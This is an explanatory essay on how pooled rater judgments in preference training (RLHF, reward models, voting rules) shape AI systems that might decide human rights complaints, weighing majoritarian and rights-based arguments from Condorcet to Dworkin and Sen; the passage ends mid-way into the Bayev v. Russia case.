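# Majority judgments as training data for AI systems that decide rights violations

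## How raters' judgments become a system's idea of a rights violation

Human rights are entitlements that people hold because they are human. Their legal force comes mainly from treaties between states, and when someone complains that a state has breached a treaty, a court or an expert committee decides whether it did. An AI model can also produce an answer to that complaint. Developers commonly teach models which answers are good by paying people, called *raters*, to judge sample outputs. The raters whose judgments enter one training set make up its *rater pool*. If the outputs concern rights, what the model classes as a violation will depend on who was in the pool and how the developers combined the raters' judgments.

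The pool of raters may differ from the people whom the system will judge. A group that supplies 5% of the raters but 15% of those people is an *under-represented group*, and it may also be the *affected group*, the one whose members bear the alleged violation. People disagree about whether a system trained on that pool's judgments can protect them. Some trust the pooled majority, while others would train on human rights law rather than preferences. Still others want developers to choose whose modelled votes count, much as one picks a jury, or want the model to learn each group's judgments separately. Several of their disagreements are about which part of the same training process causes harm.

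### Facts, a standard and a finding

When a prisoner complains of an overcrowded cell, somebody has to establish the facts (how much floor space, for how long), pick the standard (here, the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment), and decide whether the facts breach it. That decision, violation or no violation, is the *finding*.

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) splits human rights analysis into spotting the issue, recalling the rule, applying it and proposing a remedy. It leaves out the conclusion that lawyers traditionally end with, partly because human rights practitioners rarely issue a bare guilty-or-innocent verdict, and partly because it is hard to tell from a short scenario whether a violation took place. This is a problem for any training method that asks raters for a yes-or-no answer about a one-paragraph scenario. Raters who disagree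 may also differ over the facts or over the standard, and a tally of their answers doesn't show which.

Only some parts of the standard are legally binding. Treaties bind the states that joined them. UN committees interpret those treaties in General Comments, which lawyers routinely cite but which formally bind nobody. The same is true of findings. A judgment of the European Court of Human Rights binds the state concerned, while the recommendations that states give one another in the UN's Universal Periodic Review are only advisory. Even if an AI system can reason its way to the right finding, that doesn't determine whether anyone has to obey it.

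### Systems that come near it in 2026

The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) has received no reports of a fully automated court decision made without human supervision, according to its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026). The commission keeps a public register of digital tools in courts, most of them European. The register holds 176 tools, 51 of them added in 2025. Of the new ones, 33 offer decision support and two predict the outcome of litigation; one of those two, from Bulgaria, also drafts judicial acts. The lack of reports is limited evidence that no such decisions occur, because the register depends on what member states and users send in. CEPEJ also acknowledges that countries have no systematic way yet of collecting data on the effects of these tools.

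In a talk included in CDDH's *Compilation of presentations of speakers in the exchange of views* (2026), Klaudiusz Ryngielewicz of the Strasbourg court's registry distinguishes automation, which follows rules that somebody wrote down, from AI, which learns. The court uses automation heavily. For repetitive complaints, a registry lawyer enters the details, and software calculates the compensation and generates the text of the judgment. The court issued 10,412 judgments and decisions this way in 2024. Its use of AI is more modest and includes machine translation and a chatbot on trial for searching internal procedural documents. The registry's guideline is that AI should assist judicial decision-making and never replace it.

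Veronika Fikfak, a professor of human rights law, told the same meeting that the court should reject AI that predicts violations. She and Laurence Helfer had explained why in Verfassungsblog's *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (2025). People come to such a court as a last resort, and its decisions are nearly always final. A model that learns from past rulings also tends to repeat them, whereas the court reads the European Convention on Human Rights as a living instrument whose protections grow. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, goes further. In a statement carried in Scoop's *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use*, she interprets the right to an independent tribunal as requiring access to a human judge.

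The nearest thing to a counterexample is a Nevada case in which a litigant sued a state judge, alleging that the judge had left a ruling entirely to AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, a federal court dismissed the suit because judicial immunity would protect her even if the allegation were true. The court did not decide whether she had used AI or whether the law allows it. Even if she had left the ruling to AI, the order would have bound the parties because a judge issued it, so the authority would still have been hers.

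An algorithm's advisory finding can settle a case in practice, even though it has no formal authority. Fikfak warned that human supervisors often approve an algorithm's recommendation without scrutiny, or else dismiss a good one.

Thais and colleagues include tools that govern political speech among the systems that already affect people's rights. When a platform's content moderation classifier removes a post, the removal takes effect immediately, without a judge's approval. But the platform is enforcing its own terms of use. Human rights law formally binds mainly states, and the UN's principles for businesses are not legally binding. The removal therefore affects the post's author, but it is not a legal finding that anyone violated a right.

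*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes training methods in which a language model, instead of human raters, ranks another model's outputs against written principles. Developers could write such principles about rights. The grading model has no authority over any person, but its scores decide which behaviour the developers reinforce during training.

A rater's judgment is probably most likely to reach a courtroom through an ordinary chatbot. General chat models usually go through preference training, whereas Strasbourg's modules run on written rules. CEPEJ added Gemini and Copilot to its register in 2025 because legal professionals increasingly use such tools and courts now provide them to staff. From December 2027, EU law will regulate systems that help a judicial authority interpret and apply the law, and will require an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights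 before use.

### From comparisons to a trained system

The dominant form of preference training is reinforcement learning with human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne sets out four steps:

1. Raters compare or rank outputs. For a rights complaint the two outputs can be as bare as "violation" and "no violation", and the rater picks the better one.
2. If several raters judged the same complaint, the developers combine their answers into a *pooled label*. This can be a single verdict by majority, or a score such as the percentage who said yes.
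3. From these labels the developers train a *reward model*, which gives a number to any output, including outputs on complaints that no rater ever read.
4. They adjust the language model so that it more often produces outputs with high numbers.

This process depends on a *selector*, meaning whoever decides which raters to recruit and keep, what to tell them and how much weight to give each one.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical treatment of paired comparisons. It assigns each output $y$ a score $r(y)$ and takes the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ to be

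$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma(r(y)-r(y')), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely.

A small example shows what happens to a minority. A pool has 100 raters, 90 from a majority group and 10 from a minority, and all of them judge the same kind of complaint. Among the majority raters 30% see a violation, which is 27 people. Among the minority raters 90% do, which is nine. So 36 raters out of 100 see a violation, and a majority vote finds none. If the developers skip the vote and feed all 100 judgments to the reward model, the best-fitting scores make $\sigma$ of the gap equal to 0.36, which gives

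$$r(\text{violation})-r(\text{no violation})=\ln\frac{0.36}{0.64}\approx-0.575.$$

This is a mild gap, and a fair record of a pool in which more than a third dissent.

The fourth step changes that. Developers maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for straying from the *reference model*, the language model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is a number $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The solution has a simple form:

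$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta).$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained system gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability for it. Everything now hangs on the division by $\beta$. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set it between 0.01 and 0.1, and prove that the formula amounts to raising each side's share of the raters to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ that is the tenth power. If the reference model starts out evenly balanced between the two findings, then

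$$\frac{\pi(\text{violation})}{\pi(\text{no violation})}=\left(\frac{0.36}{0.64}\right)^{10}\approx 0.0032,$$

and the system finds a violation in about 0.3% of such cases. At $\beta=0.01$ the odds fall to roughly one in $10^{25}$. A sympathetic starting point would help only if it were extreme: to come out even at $\beta=0.1$, the reference model would have to favour "violation" by about 315 to 1. Nor does it help to switch to direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that does without a separate reward model, since Slocum and colleagues show that its optimum is the same.

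These figures describe the mathematical optimum. Training may stop short of it, and a real reward model has to fit thousands of different complaints at once, so 0.3% is not a forecast for any actual product. But an effect in the same direction is hard to avoid.

### Three places where the minority's judgment shrinks

The first problem is that the minority has too few raters. If the minority in the example makes up 20% of the people whom the system judges, it should have 20 raters in a hundred, not ten. The obvious remedy is to replace ten majority raters with minority raters. The table shows the effect of doing this if both groups go on judging as before, with $\beta=0.1$ and an even start.

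| Minority raters in 100 | Raters who see a violation | Majority vote | Trained system finds a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | none | 0.3% |
| 20 | 42% | none | 3.8% |
| 30 | 48% | none | 31% |
| 40 | 54% | violation | 83% |

Recruiting raters proportionally leads the system to find about twelve times as many violations, but it still misses 96% of them, if they are in fact violations. The vote flips only when minority raters make up more than a third of the pool.

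Aggregation therefore causes a second loss, which does not depend on the first. If the minority is 10% of the population, the original pool represented it proportionally, and it was still outvoted. A group that repeatedly loses like this on the matters that affect it most is a *persistent minority*, and making the pool more proportional does not help it.

Pooling the judgments into a bare "no violation" label removes the dissent that a score of 36% would pass on to the reward model. The training data for this kind of complaint then look the same as if all 100 raters had agreed. With unanimous data, the Bradley-Terry gap has no finite best value, and only the practical limits of training stop it from growing.

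The third loss is amplification, the drop from 36% to 0.3%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao and colleagues, 2024) works through the extreme case, in which a reward model faithfully records a 51 to 49 split and training maximises its reward with no penalty term. The trained model gives the 51% answer every time, a result the paper calls preference collapse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these methods, credits the paper with showing that preference collapse falls disproportionately on groups under-represented in the preference data. The formula represents only sides of a question, so this can hold only to the extent that a group is repeatedly on the minority side.

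The literature seems at first to contradict itself about the cause. The review blames collapse on a missing or weak KL penalty, while Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty itself. The formula covers both. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero the penalty disappears and the majority answer takes everything, and for a 64 to 36 split 0.1 is already close enough to zero. For a 51 to 49 split it isn't: the trained system then gives the two answers about 60% and 40% of the time. (The complaint of Slocum and colleagues is that a single dial controls both how closely the system follows its reference model and how varied its answers are.)

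This third loss is less clearly a problem for a rights finding than for a chatbot. The motivating case in *Diverse Preference Learning* is a question about the best way to reduce income inequality, where one might well want a model's answers to reflect the spread of opinion. But it would be intolerable for a tribunal to find a violation in a random 36% of identical complaints. In that setting, amplification does harm by removing a warning. A judge who sees 0.3% will think the case settled, whereas 36% would have shown that it was contested and given the judge a reason to look again.

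Sharpening towards the majority can also reduce noise when raters disagree out of carelessness. Slocum and colleagues make this point about HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they trained on, where raters disagree 37% of the time and much of the variation is thought to be random. But carelessness does not explain the split in the example above between 90% of one group and 30% of another, so this justification for sharpening does not apply there.

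Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty in two so that developers can set the variety of answers separately. At one setting, the outputs match the proportions in the pool, which means 36% in the example. They got the best results short of full proportionality, since quality began to fall as they approached it. Even at full proportionality, the method copies whatever pool it has, so it does not reduce the first two losses.

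### What the raters are there to do

Calling any of this a loss assumes that the minority raters' judgments should have counted. Whether they should have depends on why the developers asked for them. Coyne argues that raters can play three distinct roles, and that developers on most projects never say which one they want them to play.

In the first role, *extension*, raters stand in for the designers and answer as the designers would if they had the time. Coyne's clearest case is OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and an applicant who agreed with them less than 75% of the time faced a soft rejection. On this view, a selector should pick raters who agree with the designers and drop those who don't. A yes-or-no majority is usually good enough, since disagreement is noise around the designers' opinion. The nine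 minority raters who see a violation are mistaken unless the designers see one too. Coyne says worries about representation are misplaced here. This means that nobody who adopts extension can claim to have consulted the public, but not that extension is a decent way to settle rights complaints.

Raters can also supply evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact that holds whatever anybody thinks, the selector should choose raters for their knowledge. A majority verdict may then be defensible on Condorcet's argument that the majority of a large group of independent, fairly reliable judges is seldom wrong. Coyne adds that people in a given social position can often anticipate harms that outsiders miss, so the pool needs a wide range of members more than it needs correct proportions. Ten minority raters might be the best witnesses. If the evidence concerns what a community believes, the selector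 needs a representative pool and should keep the score instead of replacing it with a majority verdict. In that case 36% is the fact under study, and rounding it down to "no violation" misreports it.

The last role is *authority*. Raters' judgments count here because the raters are a random, representative sample of the public acting as a "mini-legislature". The designers must have agreed to be bound by its decisions. Coyne places jury learning, in which a practitioner chooses whose predicted judgments decide, in this role. Majority rule is the natural starting point for combining judgments. People who lose one vote have more reason to accept the result if they have a chance of winning others, but a persistent minority rarely has that chance. Coyne says both the evidence and authority roles may call for giving some groups' judgments extra weight, but does not settle what else should follow.

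Under Coyne's test, the role of raters' judgments depends on the kind of standard behind the question. If the standard holds independently of opinion, the judgments should serve as evidence. If reasonable people go on disagreeing and nothing independent settles the matter, extension or authority may be appropriate, but evidence is not. A rights complaint can raise both kinds of question. The floor space of the cell is a fact. Whether that much space is degrading is a fact about the law if the law is determinate enough, and then lawyers are the natural raters, as they are for human rights benchmarks. If the law leaves the point open, someone needs the standing to decide it. Coyne recommends breaking such tasks into parts and giving each its own pipeline, which would at least keep raters from answering both questions with a single click.

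Coyne singles out the combination of extension with authority as flatly inconsistent. Developers who combine them choose raters because they agree with the designers, then present the result as the public's judgment. They appear to hand responsibility to the raters while keeping most of the control. In the example pool, suppose the designers believe that complaints of this kind disclose no violation, and the selector drops every rater who says otherwise. This leaves a unanimous pool made up of 63 of the 90 majority raters and one of the ten minority raters.

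## The case for trusting the pooled majority

A selector who keeps every rater and gives each an equal vote can't create the appearance of agreement by dropping dissenters. Defenders of the pooled majority can also argue that a large pool is likely to be right, and that majority vote is the fair way to settle a sincere disagreement even when nobody can say who is right.

### Many raters as evidence

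The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the argument from accuracy in 1785. Suppose that a complaint has a right answer, that an odd number $n$ of raters judge it independently, and that each is right with probability $p$. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

By *Condorcet's jury theorem*, if $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises towards 1 as the pool grows. At $p=0.6$, a single rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 raters about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. A single specialist would need to be right about 98% of the time to match those 101 raters.

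Developers have relied on this kind of reasoning. Coyne quotes the Anthropic researchers who built the HH-RLHF dataset. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as worthwhile as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset. They banned a few raters who did very poor work, but otherwise did not filter raters by agreement.

### Counting people as equals

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, defends majority voting on grounds of fairness in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). People who take rights seriously disagree about what those rights require, for example on abortion or hate speech, even after careful argument. Somebody still has to decide, and a majority vote gives each person's view equal weight. Handing the question to judges only reduces the number of voters, because a divided court also decides by majority. A panel of experts hired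 to judge rights complaints would likewise need a vote when its members disagreed.

Condorcet's argument assumes that there is a right answer, whereas Waldron's assumes only that people disagree in good faith. A developer might want to use both arguments. Coyne considers evidence and authority the most plausible pair of roles to combine, and borrows the philosopher David Estlund's comparison to juries, whose verdicts people have reason to comply with both because juries track the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

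A defender can add that majorities often protect minorities. An elected Congress passed the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and 62% of Irish voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015. A broad pool is also harder for an interested party to sway. Reversing a 7 to 5 verdict on a panel of twelve requires winning over two people, while reversing the same split among 1,200 raters, 700 to 500, requires winning over 101. This protects the verdict against outsiders who lobby or bribe raters, but not against a selector who recruits a skewed pool.

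### When most raters are usually wrong

Condorcet's theorem also implies that if $p$ is below one half, a larger pool makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If raters average 36% accuracy on a harm that they don't experience, the majority verdict of 101 raters is right about 0.2% of the time. The pool of 90 majority-group and 10 minority-group raters in the earlier example has this average accuracy if the complaints are genuine, since only 36 of the 100 see a violation.

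If the complaints are not genuine, the same 36 raters are mistaken. Average accuracy is then 64%, and a majority of 101 is right about 99.8% of the time. The tally is identical in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which one applies. To trust the majority here, we need a separate reason to believe that most raters can recognise this kind of harm. Defenders of the pooled majority usually assume that most raters can, and their opponents deny it.

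The theorem also requires independence, meaning that one rater's mistake must not make another's more likely. Raters who read the same instructions and lead similar lives tend to miss the same things. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on four of five equally common kinds of complaint, but only 20% of the time on the fifth. Each is then right 60% of the time overall, and if their errors were independent, the majority of a pool of 101 would be right about 98% of the time. Instead, the majority gets nearly all of the first four kinds right and nearly all of the fifth wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time, and adding more raters would not help. If the fifth kind consists mostly of one group's complaints, most of the errors fall on that group.

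High average accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that a pool is reliable. In *From Efficiency to Equity*, Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025) separate a preference model's average error across its users from its error on the user it serves worst, and report that large inequalities can persist in models with high overall accuracy. Measuring this requires knowing which rater gave which judgment. Several prominent datasets omit that information, including the Helpful and Harmless data, for which Anthropic's researchers had hoped for crowd wisdom, so outsiders can't use the published data to check whether the crowd's mistakes cluster on particular raters.

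### Waldron's conditions and the persistent minority

Waldron's defense of majorities assumes a society whose courts and democratic institutions, including a legislature elected by universal suffrage, are in reasonably good order. Most people in it must be committed to individual and minority rights, and their disagreements about those rights must be substantial and in good faith. He does not claim that his argument holds where these conditions fail.

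A rater pool fails the first condition because nobody elected the raters, and the people whom the system judges can't vote them out. Legislators also debate before they vote, and a group that cares intensely about one issue can trade its support on others. Raters who make comparisons on their own can do neither. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) likewise urge developers to pair voting with channels for debate. Waldron's argument therefore supports a rater pool only to the extent that the pool resembles a legislature, and a crowd of paid workers hardly does.

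The condition about commitment to rights is harder to judge. In 2009 about 57% of Swiss voters backed a ban on building new minarets, so majorities that support minority rights in general do not support all of them. A rater can also sincerely back a ban on discrimination but fail to recognise a case of it. In the earlier example, only 30% of majority-group raters see a violation, but the group as a whole might still overwhelmingly approve of the right in question.

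Waldron answers the charge of majority tyranny by distinguishing the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights the vote is about. On many contested questions, these groups don't match. For example, there are women on both sides of the abortion debate. In such cases, losing a vote doesn't show that anyone has oppressed you. Tyranny becomes a serious worry when the groups coincide, so that the people who keep losing are those whose rights are at stake. They nearly coincide in the example pool, where 90% of the affected group is on the losing side. Waldron's defence therefore depends on how often real ratings divide this way, which is an empirical question.

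Arash Abizadeh, whom Coyne cites as a sceptic about majority rule, raises a more basic objection. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), he argues that equal votes do not give people equal power. People whose judgments many others share get their way more often, and members of a persistent minority lack this advantage. In the example pool, ten minority raters who vote as a bloc need 41 of the 90 majority-group raters to reach 51 votes, while the majority group can reach 51 without any minority votes. If majority rule is justified because it treats people as equals, then equality also calls for institutions that check the majority. His main example is federalism, which gives a national minority control of its own province.

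A majoritarian can reply that every faction with unpopular opinions loses repeatedly, including factions that want to take rights away from others, and that surely they are not all owed a veto. But a persistent minority loses on the matters that affect it most, so a faction that keeps failing to restrict other people's lives doesn't qualify as one. Any developer who accepts Abizadeh's point still has a problem, because somebody has to decide which groups count.

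### What reward learning does with a majority

All of this assumes that training on pooled judgments favours the majority's answer. That is true when there are only two possible answers, but it may not be when there are three or more.

Suppose that 100 raters rank three answers to the overcrowded prisoner's complaint. Sixty prefer "no violation", then "violation, pay compensation", then "violation, release the prisoner". The other forty put compensation first, release second and "no violation" last. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that the Bradley-Terry model, if nothing restricts the rewards it can assign, ranks answers by *Borda count*. This is an old voting rule that adds up an answer's vote shares against each of its rivals:

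| Answer | Share against the other two | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | 0.6 + 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Violation, pay compensation | 0.4 + 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Violation, release the prisoner | 0.4 + 0.0 | 0.4 |

Compensation wins, although 60% of the raters put "no violation" first. This departure from majority rule helps the people who see a violation, but it can just as easily hurt them. If the 60% had preferred "violation", and the other 40% had ranked "no violation" first and "no violation, prisoner pays costs" second, "no violation" would have won. Removing the release option from the first example also makes "no violation" win, by 60 to 40. So whoever drafts the answers has some control over the result, even if the raters never change their minds.

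Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, judges voting rules by whether they satisfy certain *axioms*:

- *Pareto optimality*: if every rater prefers one answer to another, the result must rank it higher.
- *Majority consistency*: an answer that more than half of the raters rank first must come first.
- *Condorcet consistency*: an answer that beats every rival head to head must come first.
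- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some complete ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the result must be that ranking.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that standard reward learning meets only the first of these. They attribute its success in practice to developers usually paying for only one rater per comparison, since a second would double the cost. If exactly one rater judges each pair, reward learning satisfies both Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency, though it can violate Pareto optimality.

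This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because each comparison has only one rater and the "majority" is therefore a single person. If the pool is split 90 to 10 between two groups, a randomly assigned rater comes from the larger group nine times out of ten. Using one rater per comparison also undercuts the appeal to Condorcet's theorem, under which majority judgments are reliable when many people answer the same question. Any benefit from pooling judgments has to come from the reward model generalising across similar complaints.

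The other route is to collect several judgments on each pair and train only on the majority label. Xiao and colleagues prove that reward learning then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat, and that all four axioms hold if the raters' rankings are complete. In the example, "no violation" beats both of its rivals, so it now comes first. The majority gets the answer it wanted, but the forty dissenters lose the compromise that the less faithful method had given them, so satisfying the majority axioms is not obviously progress for a persistent minority. In the same paper, they propose a test called group preference matching, meant to secure fairness across subgroups, and find that reward learning fails it.

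### Agreement that training can overturn

These results apply to a reward model that can give any score to any answer. A real reward model has to score answers from their features, and its last step is commonly a weighted sum of features extracted by a language model. If those features stay fixed, the reward is *linear* in them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that under this restriction the Bradley-Terry method can violate even Pareto optimality, meaning that the trained reward can rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second.

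Their construction starts with three answers that two blocs of raters rank in opposite orders. They add a near-copy of each answer, positioned so that both blocs slightly prefer one of the copies to its original. Training penalises the reward model for every disagreement with a rater, and most of the penalty comes from the large differences that the blocs dispute. The weights that best fit those differences happen to score the copy that both blocs prefer below its original. Because the difference between the two is tiny, this error adds almost nothing to the penalty.

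Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to spending a finite budget, most of which goes to common comparisons and those between very different answers. They also found that a more flexible reward model does not, in general, solve the problem. Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their weights. Changing the data helps more. If the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and all have the same length, a linear reward respects unanimous preferences as long as at least two voters differ. Even then, it can depart from the majority's ranking, and if the lengths vary, it is no longer guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences.

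| Reward model and training data | Pareto optimality | Pairwise majority consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, several raters per comparison | holds | can fail |
| Unrestricted, one rater per comparison | can fail | holds |
| Unrestricted, majority taken first | holds | holds |
| Linear, several raters per comparison | can fail | can fail |
| Linear, majority taken first | can fail | holds |
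| Linear, idealised uniform comparisons | holds | can fail |
| Linear, Copeland-based rule of Ge and colleagues | holds | holds |

The rule in the last row fills the ranking from the top down. It picks the answer with the most head-to-head victories among those that a linear reward could put at each position. It never reverses a unanimous preference, and it satisfies majority consistency. Micha (2025) notes in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, a one-page summary that shares its title with the longer paper, that the widely used algorithm satisfies none of these properties.

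"Can fail" means that someone has built an example in which the axiom fails, without showing how often this happens. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods. Raters in a large pool will also rarely be unanimous about anything. Hollender and Kraiczy accept this, and apply their result mainly to systems trained on a few written principles, treating each principle as a voter. One output could then be worse than another on every principle and still earn a higher reward. For human raters, failures of majority consistency matter more, because they don't require unanimity and can arise simply from a third option.

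### Averaging two groups

Some developers would combine people's values rather than their votes. The Moral Machine project asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed fitting each participant with a preference vector, which is a list of weights on features such as the number of people killed, and then averaging the vectors. An average sounds like a compromise, so one might expect a 30% minority to get its way in about 30% of disputes.

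Feffer and colleagues show that it gets less. They take a minority that forms a share $\alpha$ of the population, assume that everyone within a group has the same preferences, and draw cases evenly from all directions. Two groups whose vectors stand at an angle $\omega$ disagree on a fraction $\omega/180°$ of cases. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the average vector and the majority's, the minority wins a fraction $\varphi/\omega$ of the disputed ones, where

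$$\tan\varphi=\frac{\alpha\sin\omega}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\omega}.$$

Working this through for two sizes of minority gives:

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes won by a 10% minority | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 8.7% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 7.0% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 2.3% | 13% |

The minority's share shrinks as the disagreement widens, so averaging protects the minority least when it has the most to lose. The minority is still better off than under a separate majority vote on each case, because it would lose every vote. Real groups are not uniform. Feffer and colleagues assume uniformity only to simplify the analysis, and they do not expect the problem to disappear without that assumption.

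All these figures assume that people answer honestly. If they answer strategically, members of the majority can exaggerate their preferences to cancel out the minority's influence. Whenever the two groups settle into a stable pair of strategies (a pure Nash equilibrium), the majority wins every dispute. This requires no coordination, but members of the groups must know how large each group is and which way the average leans. Paid raters who see one comparison at a time seldom know either, so the figures for honest answers are probably the better guide to ordinary training. An open consultation on an AI system's values, with organised campaigns on each side, would be closer to the strategic case.

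Feffer and colleagues also consider letting one randomly chosen person's preferences decide each dispute. A 30% minority would then decide 30% of disputes, and nobody would have a reason to lie about their preferences. But the outcome would depend heavily on chance, and people may not accept an important decision made by a random stranger.

Reward learning usually fits one model to everybody's answers instead of averaging separate models. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) compares that approach with several voting rules on the Moral Machine data, grouping participants by country and concentrating on cases with high disagreement. The combined model performed much like approval voting, in which the option with the most supporters wins each round. The paper infers that the combined model is biased towards plurality and majority opinions. This is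 indirect evidence about rights complaints, since the voters were countries and the subject was car crashes, but it comes from real disagreements rather than constructed ones.

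## The case for training on human rights law instead of preferences

Voting rules, averages and reward models are different ways of combining people's preferences. Many human rights lawyers reject preferences as the starting point. They believe a right exists to limit what a majority may do to a person, so no count of preferences can define when somebody has violated it.

A majority can be wrong about whether it is violating a minority's rights. People often say things like "Most people here support this law, and it violates human rights," and others understand them. If a violation were whatever most raters call one, that sentence would be a contradiction, and a majority that approved of how it treated a minority could never violate that minority's rights. The correctness of a finding must therefore depend on some standard besides the majority's opinion. For the lawyers, that standard is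 the treaties, together with the courts and committees that interpret them.

Waldron could accept all of this, since he defends the majority's authority to settle disagreements about rights without claiming that it is always right. Thais and colleagues make the same distinction for AI. Preference training bases a model's behaviour on aggregated human judgment, whereas their benchmark tests whether a model recognises duties that states formally owe. They call the two approaches complementary.

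### Preferences about other people's lives

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a well-known argument against deciding some questions by adding up preferences. He distinguished *personal preferences*, about the goods and opportunities people want for themselves, from *external preferences*, about what other people should get. He argued that counting external preferences violates the principle that makes adding up preferences seem fair, which is that each person counts as one and nobody as more than one.

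Suppose a town must decide who gets the public hall on Friday evenings. Ten members of a religious minority want to pray there, eight people want to play badminton, and the other 82 residents would never use it. If the town counts only the preferences of people who would use the hall, the worshippers win 10 to 8. But 60 of the other 82 dislike the religion and side with the badminton players, while 22 side with the worshippers, so counting everyone's preferences gives 68 to 32 against prayer. The worshippers lose because of what their neighbours think of them, even though more people want to use the hall for prayer than for badminton.

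H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, replied in 1979 that nobody is counted twice here. Each of the 60 has one vote, and ignoring it would be undercounting. Ignoring external preferences would also exclude the 22 who supported the worshippers without wanting the hall for themselves. Hart is probably right about the arithmetic, but the complaint remains that the 60 votes rest on the idea that one group's way of life deserves less, which is hard to reconcile with a procedure meant to treat people as equals.

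Dworkin doubted that any voting procedure could filter out external preferences, which are preferences about what other people should get, because people's preferences for themselves can depend on them. A white student who wants white classmates wants something for himself, but only because of what he thinks of black people. Dworkin therefore relied on rights, which take a decision away from the majority in advance when external preferences are likely to drive it.

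A developer who trains on comparisons faces a worse version of the same difficulty, because a click doesn't record the rater's reason. Most raters also have no personal stake in the complaints they judge, so any answer they give about the prisoner's overcrowded cell concerns how somebody else may be treated. Dworkin's argument doesn't apply to raters who judge in good faith whether the treatment breaches a standard, because they aren't expressing a preference. But reward learning processes their answers in the same way as those of raters who just dislike prisoners.

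### Two people and one book

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that rights can conflict even with a unanimous preference. His example involves a prudish man, Prude, a lewd man, Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude thinks nobody should read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather see Prude forced to read it.

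| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If each man controls only his own reading, Prude's refusal to read puts "nobody" above "Prude", and Lewd's wish to read puts "Lewd" above "nobody". Both men put "Prude" above "Lewd", and Pareto optimality requires the result to respect a unanimous preference. The ranking is therefore circular: Prude above Lewd, Lewd above nobody, nobody above Prude. Any choice either overrides one man's control over his own reading or goes against a preference they share.

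A reward model gives each answer a single score, and scores can't form a cycle, so it has to break one of the three requirements. If it trains on both men's comparisons and nothing restricts its scores, it ranks the options by Borda count. "Prude reads it" gets 1.0 against "Lewd" and 0.5 against "nobody", for a total of 1.5. "Nobody" totals 1.0 and "Lewd" 0.5. The system would give the book to the one person who refuses to read it, without any minority having lost a vote.

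Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, answered Sen in 1974 by treating rights as limits on what society may rank. People exercise their rights, and society chooses only among the options that remain. Prude then leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, although both would have preferred that Prude read it instead. Someone who wants a system to follow human rights law has to accept that a right can override a preference everyone shares.

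The problem again comes from external preferences, here about what the other man reads. But neither Dworkin nor Sen lists the matters that should be left to the individual. Reading a novel at home clearly belongs on such a list, but most complaints that reach a court are harder to classify. Human rights law is appealing because it provides a list, along with half a century of decisions about the limits of each right.

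### Popular support as a one-way argument

In 2013 Russia made it an offence to promote "non-traditional sexual relationships" to minors, including by presenting them as socially equivalent to heterosexual ones. The lower house of its parliament approved the bill unanimously. Three activists complained to the European Court of Human Rights about fines for displaying banners about homosexuality, and the Court decided their case, *Bayev and Others v. Russia*, in 2017.

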